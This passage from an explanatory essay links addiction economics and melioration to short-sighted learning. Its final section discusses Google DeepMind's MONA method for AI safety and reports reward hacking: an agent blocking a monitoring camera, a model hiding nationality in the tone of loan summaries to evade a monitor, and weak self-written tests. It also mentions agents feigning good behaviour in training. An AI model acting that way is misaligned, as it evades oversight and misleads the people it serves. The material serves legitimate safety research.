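Announced price rises provide a direct test of rational addiction against melioration. Early studies found that Americans bought fewer cigarettes when the price was going to rise the following year. But Gruber and Köszegi (2001) pointed out in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* that smokers could rarely have known about the rise that early. Of 160 state tax changes between 1973 and 1996, legislatures passed only 8 at least a year before they took effect. The effect on purchases also reversed when Gruber and Köszegi allowed for separate trends in each state.

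Gruber and Köszegi looked at the months between the passing of a cigarette tax rise and the date it took effect. They used birth records from 1989 to 1996, which showed how much new mothers in most states had smoked. Smoking fell before the tax rose, and they said this clearly rules out myopic models of addiction.

This is the strongest evidence against melioration as a complete account of smoking. It counts against the claim that smokers give the future no weight (μ = 0), but not against the claim that they give it too little. Pregnant women also have unusual reasons to think ahead about smoking. Smokers probably differ in how much weight they give the future, since *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically.

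The theory of rational addiction also has trouble explaining some of what smokers do. Gruber and Köszegi note that smokers fail at quitting and pay for help with self-control, though a rational addict has no reason to do either. They changed one part of Becker and Murphy's model so that smokers give extra weight to the present each time they choose. Both the original and the revised model predict that smoking will fall before an announced tax rise, and Gruber and Köszegi could not distinguish between the two with their data.

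Ainslie's theory starts from the same discount pattern. Herrnstein used to illustrate it by asking people to imagine winning a lottery. Many preferred $100 tomorrow to $115 a week later, but most of those people chose the $115 when both payments were a year further off. Ainslie (2015) traces this reversal to a hyperbolic discount curve, in which a reward loses value quickly over the first short delay and more slowly after that. The same curve can lead a drinker who sincerely prefers sobriety in the morning to prefer a drink by evening.

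This explains why people bind themselves in advance, which melioration does not. People who expect to change their minds have a reason to do so, and even pigeons and rats can learn to, but someone who has never noticed the internality has no such reason. Ainslie thinks people mostly control themselves by treating today's choice as a test case for all similar choices, so that one drink puts every future sober evening at risk. I think abstinence suits such a rule only because a single drink clearly breaks it.

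 It is harder to say which drink breaks a rule of moderation.

Ainslie's approach also addresses a gap in Heyman's theory, which does not explain why people who have learned to take the global frame ever abandon it. *How do people choose between local and global bookkeeping?* (1996), a reply to Heyman, argued that this choice requires bargaining between a person's present and future selves, though it allowed that melioration is probably important in new addictions. Another reply, *Addiction as choice?* (1996), agreed that addiction is a matter of choice but suggested that other theories of choice might explain it better than melioration.

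The dispute over calling addiction a brain disease is about whether drugs take away the ability to choose. Heyman accepts that drugs change the brain but argues that no one has shown that these changes cause compulsive use. He cites an experiment in which rats took large amounts of cocaine for weeks and then chose between cocaine and saccharin. They typically chose saccharin more than 75% of the time. When the experimenters made saccharin slower or harder to get, the rats chose cocaine more often, but never more than half the time.

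In *Control versus causation of addiction*, neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson replied that Heyman had found useful ways to control drug use but probably had not explained relapse. They doubted that immediate rewards and clouded judgment are enough to account for it. Holton and Berridge (2014) later took a middle position in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*. They hold that the brain's dopamine system is central to addiction and that people cannot directly control this system but may still control how it affects what they do. That position is compatible with both the high rates of quitting and the difficulty of quitting.

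### Internalities and taxes

Economists have traditionally justified cigarette taxes by the harm that smokers do to others. Under the theory of rational addiction, a tax should cover only this harm, because smokers have already taken the harm to themselves into account. Gruber and Köszegi argued that a tax should also cover the harm smokers do to themselves through internalities, a word Herrnstein and colleagues had used in 1993. They estimated that a pack of cigarettes does about $30 of harm to the smoker, about 100 times the harm to others. Even if smokers were only modestly inconsistent, the best tax would be at least $1 a pack higher than under rational addiction.

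The extra tax can be much smaller than the harm because it only needs to cover the part that smokers neglect. In the worked example, a user who ignores the internality needs a tax of 3.5 to reach the best level of use, but a user who gives it half its proper weight needs only 1.75. The right tax depends heavily on how short-sighted people are. In a separate article, Gruber put the necessary cigarette tax at $5 to $10 a pack.

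The term "internality" has also broadened in meaning. The Tax Policy Center, a US research group, defines internalities as costs that people impose on themselves but overlook, whether through limited self-control, inattention or poor information. Melioration is only one way people can overlook such costs, and Gruber and Köszegi's model uses discounting instead.

A writer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that people should be free to decide how much their future health matters. In the worked example, a tax of 2 raises the meliorator's average from 3.6 to 4.8, but it leads a maximizer to give up the drug, which lowers the maximizer's average from 6.05 to 6.00. The case for the tax therefore depends on how many users of each kind there are and whether a government can find that out.

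Such taxes also take a larger share of income from poorer people if they consume more of the product. But *Sin Taxes*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that poorer people may also gain the most in health if they make larger mistakes and respond more to the tax. Gruber reports that a 10% rise in cigarette prices reduces smoking by about 10% among low-income smokers.

Recent policy work makes a broader case for these taxes. The United Nations' *Handbook on Health Taxes for Developing Countries* (2025) describes taxes on tobacco, alcohol and sugary drinks as a way to improve health by raising prices. *Taxing Harmful Habits* (Van Oordt and Rosenberg, 2026) adds that such taxes raise revenue, and recommends matching each product's tax to the harm the product can do. It also recommends taxing all unhealthy products, including newer ones such as nicotine pouches, because consumers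 can otherwise switch to untaxed ones.

Most governments could tax these products much more heavily. Gupta, Jalles and Petri-Hidalgo (2025), in *Estimating Health Tax Capacity, Effort, and Potential*, estimate that countries collect tobacco taxes worth 0.4% of GDP on average and could feasibly collect 1.5%. Tax rates are 35% of the feasible level for beer, 25% for spirits and 15% for sugary drinks.

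## Myopic optimization: learning rules that ignore later effects

A tax can offset an internality, but it does not explain why anyone ignores one. A person or animal trying to earn as much as possible may still meliorate if it learns by myopic optimization, which means adjusting its behavior to raise immediate reward without counting the effects on later reward.

### How a reward maximizer ends up matching

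Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, proved that this omission leads to matching. The proof applies the two brackets that separate melioration from maximization to any number of options. If a learner chooses option a with probability p_a and earns v_a on average each time it does, then at a maximum every small change in its behavior satisfies

Σ v_a·dp_a + Σ p_a·dv_a = 0

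The second sum is the internality, and a learner that ignores it stops changing its choice probabilities when the first sum is zero. These probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. The first sum can therefore be zero for every possible change only if all the options in use have the same v_a, which is the matching law.

The proof holds for any method the learner uses to search for the maximum, including melioration and the actor-critic. The actor-critic is a standard machine learning technique that makes a choice more likely when its reward exceeds the running average.

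In Sakai and Fukai's example, the chance of reward depends on the current choice and the one before it.

| Previous choice | Chance of reward from option 1 | Chance of reward from option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Option 2 | 1 | 0.4 |

A learner that picks option 1 with a fixed probability p, whatever it did last time, earns an average of 1 − p each time it picks option 1 and 0.4 − 0.2p each time it picks option 2. The two options yield the same average at p = 0.75, where the learner earns 0.25 per choice. The best fixed probability is 0.25, which earns 0.45 per choice. Alternating between the options earns 0.6.

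Some learners do not end up matching. Q-learning estimates the reward from each option and chooses the better one more often. At the matching point both options yield the same reward, so a Q-learner with no memory of its choices would go back to choosing them equally often. In the simulations, a Q-learner that strongly favored the higher estimate ended up choosing only option 2, which yields a reward of 0.4, more than matching does.

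To alternate, a learner has to remember its last choice. Sakai and Fukai call this kind of stored information a state variable, and they propose using it to avoid matching. If the learner records everything about the past that affects reward, the reward from an option in a given state no longer depends on the learner's habits. The second sum then disappears, and the rule that ignores it reaches the maximum unless it gets stuck at a lower local maximum.

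They tested this on a task in which reward depended on the last two choices as well as the current one. The best pattern is to choose each option twice before switching, which earns 0.9 per choice. An actor-critic that recorded both previous choices earned this maximum. Versions that recorded one previous choice or none earned less than was possible even with their limited memory.

In the Harvard game, memory alone would not be enough to maximize total reward, because the short-term option gives a larger immediate reward in every state. The learner must also credit each choice with the value of the state it leads to, as Sakai and Fukai's actor-critic does. Sakai and Fukai do not explain how a brain learns which parts of the past to record.

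### Is melioration rational for someone who has to learn the rules?

Sims and colleagues examined how much a person could work out in one session of the Harvard game. Twelve students made 800 choices each in about 45 minutes, and every choice paid two cents or nothing. If n is the number of maximizing choices in the last ten, the chances of reward were

maximizing option: (2/3)(n/10)
short-term option: 1/3 + (2/3)(n/10)

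Always choosing the maximizing option would earn $10.67 on average, and never choosing it would earn $5.33. The students chose it on 46.4% of trials and earned an average of $7.72, slightly less than the $8.00 expected from pressing at random. Seven significantly favored the short-term option, three favored the maximizing option, and two had no clear preference. The group's choices did not change significantly during the session, though two students moved toward maximizing.

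Sims and colleagues then built a Bayesian learner, a program that starts with many hypotheses and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. They gave it each student's choices and rewards, from which it had to infer how many past choices matter, which sequences of past choices are equivalent, and the chance of reward in each case. It started by treating every window from 0 to 10 choices as equally likely. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten choices, but the chance of reward depends only on n, the count of choices of one option, which has 11 possible values. They did not build this rule into the learner.

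For roughly the first 200 trials, the simplest hypothesis, that past choices have no effect, was the most probable. Even after 800 trials, the evidence did not clearly favor a window of ten. A learner that sees no effect of past choices compares only the two options' rewards, and the short-term option always gives 1/3 more. By the learner's estimates after 400 trials, pure melioration was the best strategy and pure maximization the worst for about half of the students. Sims and colleagues concluded that melioration can be a rational attempt to maximize total reward.

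The students' own choices determined what evidence they saw, so poor exploration could have misled them. Sims and colleagues therefore let 24 simulated learners make their own choices, and the simulated learners also came to favor the short-term option. The researchers calculated that a learner choosing at random would need more than 20,000 trials, or nearly 24 hours of play, to find out that maximizing is better.

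But random choice is a poor way to explore this game. It produces ten identical choices in a row only about 0.2% of the time, so the player almost never sees the payoff from consistent maximizing. A player who repeats the last choice 75% of the time does so about 7.5% of the time. In the simulations, this strategy revealed the payoffs in roughly the time the students had. Deliberately pressing one button fifty times and then the other fifty times would be quicker still. The player would soon be winning about two thirds of the time on one and one third on the other, a difference too large to put down to luck.

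Sims and colleagues told the students that they could win between about $5 and $11, and the screen showed a running total. A student with less than $4 at the halfway point therefore had some reason to try something different, so Sims and colleagues are only partly right that nothing in the task suggests that long runs would help. The analysis does not address whether people explored as well as they could have.

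The conclusion also depends on what the learner assumes at the start. People tend to expect simple rising relationships like the one in this game, and a learner with the same expectation would do better. But even when Sims and colleagues built in the fact that only the count of maximizing choices mattered, the learner needed several thousand trials to learn the payoffs accurately. A player can, however, discover which option is better in the long run without knowing the payoffs accurately.

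For most of the session, students whose evidence favored maximizing went on to maximize more, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9. With only 12 people, a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance. Habit would also produce this pattern, because a student who often maximized would see more evidence for it and probably keep doing it.

Uncertainty is least convincing as an explanation of melioration in people who already know the answer. Some volunteers in the 1993 experiment still meliorated after the strongest hint. I think the Bayesian analysis shows that melioration in a Harvard game is weak evidence of irrationality, but does not show that it is the best a person could do.

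### Discounting later rewards and leaving them out

A player could also understand the game perfectly and still choose the short-term option out of impatience. Let δ be the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each trial of delay. In Sims and colleagues' game, one maximizing choice costs 1/3 of a reward now and adds 1/15 to the chance of reward on each of the next ten trials. It is worth making if

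(1/15)(δ + δ² + … + δ¹⁰) > 1/3

This holds when δ is above about 0.87. Each trial took about 3.4 seconds, so a fully informed player would meliorate only if rewards lost at least 13% of their value every 3.4 seconds. At that rate, a reward one minute away is worth about 8% of an immediate one. The students received all their money at the end of the session, so impatience for money cannot explain their choices. At most, they might have enjoyed seeing a win on the screen sooner.

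A meliorator leaves out the left side of the inequality, so the discount factor makes no difference. Even someone who values later rewards fully (δ = 1) will meliorate if they don't count the effect of their choices on those rewards. Counting only part of the effect multiplies the left side by the weight μ. A perfectly patient player maximizes if μ is above 0.5, while a player with δ = 0.9 needs a μ of at least 0.85.

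A player who cares only about the next reward behaves just like a meliorator in the Harvard game, but quite differently in Sakai and Fukai's example. There, a player who knows the payoffs and wants only the next reward will choose option 2 after option 1, and option 1 after option 2. This alternation is the best possible pattern and earns 0.6 per choice. A perfectly patient learner that ignores its past choices ends up matching and earns 0.25.

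The essay *IID vs Myopia* describes short-sighted agents by how much weight each decision gives to each reward. These weights can represent exponential discounting, hyperbolic discounting and an agent that counts only the next reward. They do not seem to capture a meliorator, which ignores one of the ways its actions affect reward.

Recent evidence suggests that people can be short-sighted in what they learn as well as in what they want. Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich (2026), in *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, found that people rely too much on immediate information about rewards, even when it is no more useful than later information. The bias grew stronger over time and appeared when people learned by watching others choose. Someone with this bias would easily miss an internality, because its effects come late.

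### Making AI systems short-sighted on purpose

Some AI researchers want to use short-sighted learning as a safety measure. Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by rewarding its actions, usually counting rewards from later in the task as well as immediate ones. Systems trained this way sometimes find high-scoring behavior that their designers do not want, which researchers call reward hacking. Some hacks take several steps, such as blocking a monitor and then breaking a rule. Ordinary training reinforces the first step because the second brings a reward.

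Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a way to prevent this, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). An overseer estimates how much each action will help with the rest of the task, and the training adds this approval to the action's immediate reward. The system learns to maximize only this sum for each action, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0. It can still learn a long plan, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

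The approval corrects for an internality, as a tax or bonus would. In the Harvard game, a system trained with MONA would choose the maximizing option if that option earned over 1/3 more approval than the short-term option. An overseer who understood the game would give the maximizing option 2/3 more, the full value of its later effects. In theory, perfect approval makes the short-sighted system behave optimally.

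The team compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks. In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model wrote tests that were correct but so simple that poor code could pass them. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

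In the second task, the same model summarized a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With rewards of +1 and −1, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. Under ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, such as by describing an English applicant more negatively than an otherwise identical Welsh one. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

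In the third task, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it sees this happen. The agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final results from the MONA team's published data and describes a small follow-up in which Heath replaced the original approval from a perfect overseer with approval from simple trained classifiers.

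| Training method | Intended behavior | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 11.9% | 0.0% |

Heath's best run avoided hacking, but it also mostly failed at the task, and an agent that can't do the task has little chance to hack it. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. The follow-up therefore provides little evidence about whether MONA stays safe with an imperfect overseer.

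How the overseer judges each step makes a large difference. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The hidden signals came back because a summary that revealed nationality led to better-scoring decisions. The researchers concluded that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, not on what happens afterwards.

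Under this rule, MONA would probably not discover a strategy like move 37 in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which baffled expert players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as code that stores the expected answers to the tests. In January 2025, the team presented it as preparation for much more capable AI systems and did not recommend it for the systems of the day.

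### Does short-sighted training produce short-sighted agents?

Training that ignores later rewards can still produce a system that plans ahead. If an overseer approves actions for their long-term results, a system can earn more approval by predicting those results itself. Some defenders of myopic training accept this but still favor it because they think people are better at judging a proposed action than at designing a reward with no loopholes, and would disapprove of an obviously harmful step. Critics reply that an overseer has to predict an action's results to judge it, and a system could mislead the overseer about those results.

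*Open Problems with Myopia* explores this gap with an example much like the Harvard game. Pressing a button gains the agent 1 point in this round but loses it 10 in the next. Here the designers want the agent to press it, because an agent that gives up reward now for more later might also behave well during training so that it can pursue other goals afterwards.

Even an agent that cares only about the current round might not press the button. It could reason that the agent in the previous round thinks the same way, so if it refrains, the previous agent probably refrained too and saved it 10 points. It might also refrain because it doesn't know which round it is in. Suppose pressing costs 10 points in every round after the thousandth. An agent that thinks it has more than a 10% chance of already being in one of those rounds does better by not pressing.

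Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA removes the incentive to learn multi-step hacks. They accept that a model might pursue such hacks for other reasons, or stumble on one by accident. They also show that looking further ahead can reduce reward, with an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91. Their experiments support the claim about incentives, but they tested how the systems behaved, not whether the systems thought about later steps.

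The MONA paper does not cite Herrnstein, so the comparison with melioration is an analogy. In both cases, a short-sighted learner changes the conditions it will face later without aiming to. In the Harvard game, a system trained on immediate reward, without an overseer's approval as an added signal, would settle on the short-term option and earn half of the possible reward.

Herrnstein's volunteers lost money they wanted by ignoring later effects, whereas MONA's designers accept a loss of some measured reward because they do not trust the measure. Sakai and Fukai's remedy for matching was to credit each choice with the value of the state it leads to. Ordinary reinforcement learning already does this, and MONA deliberately removes it.
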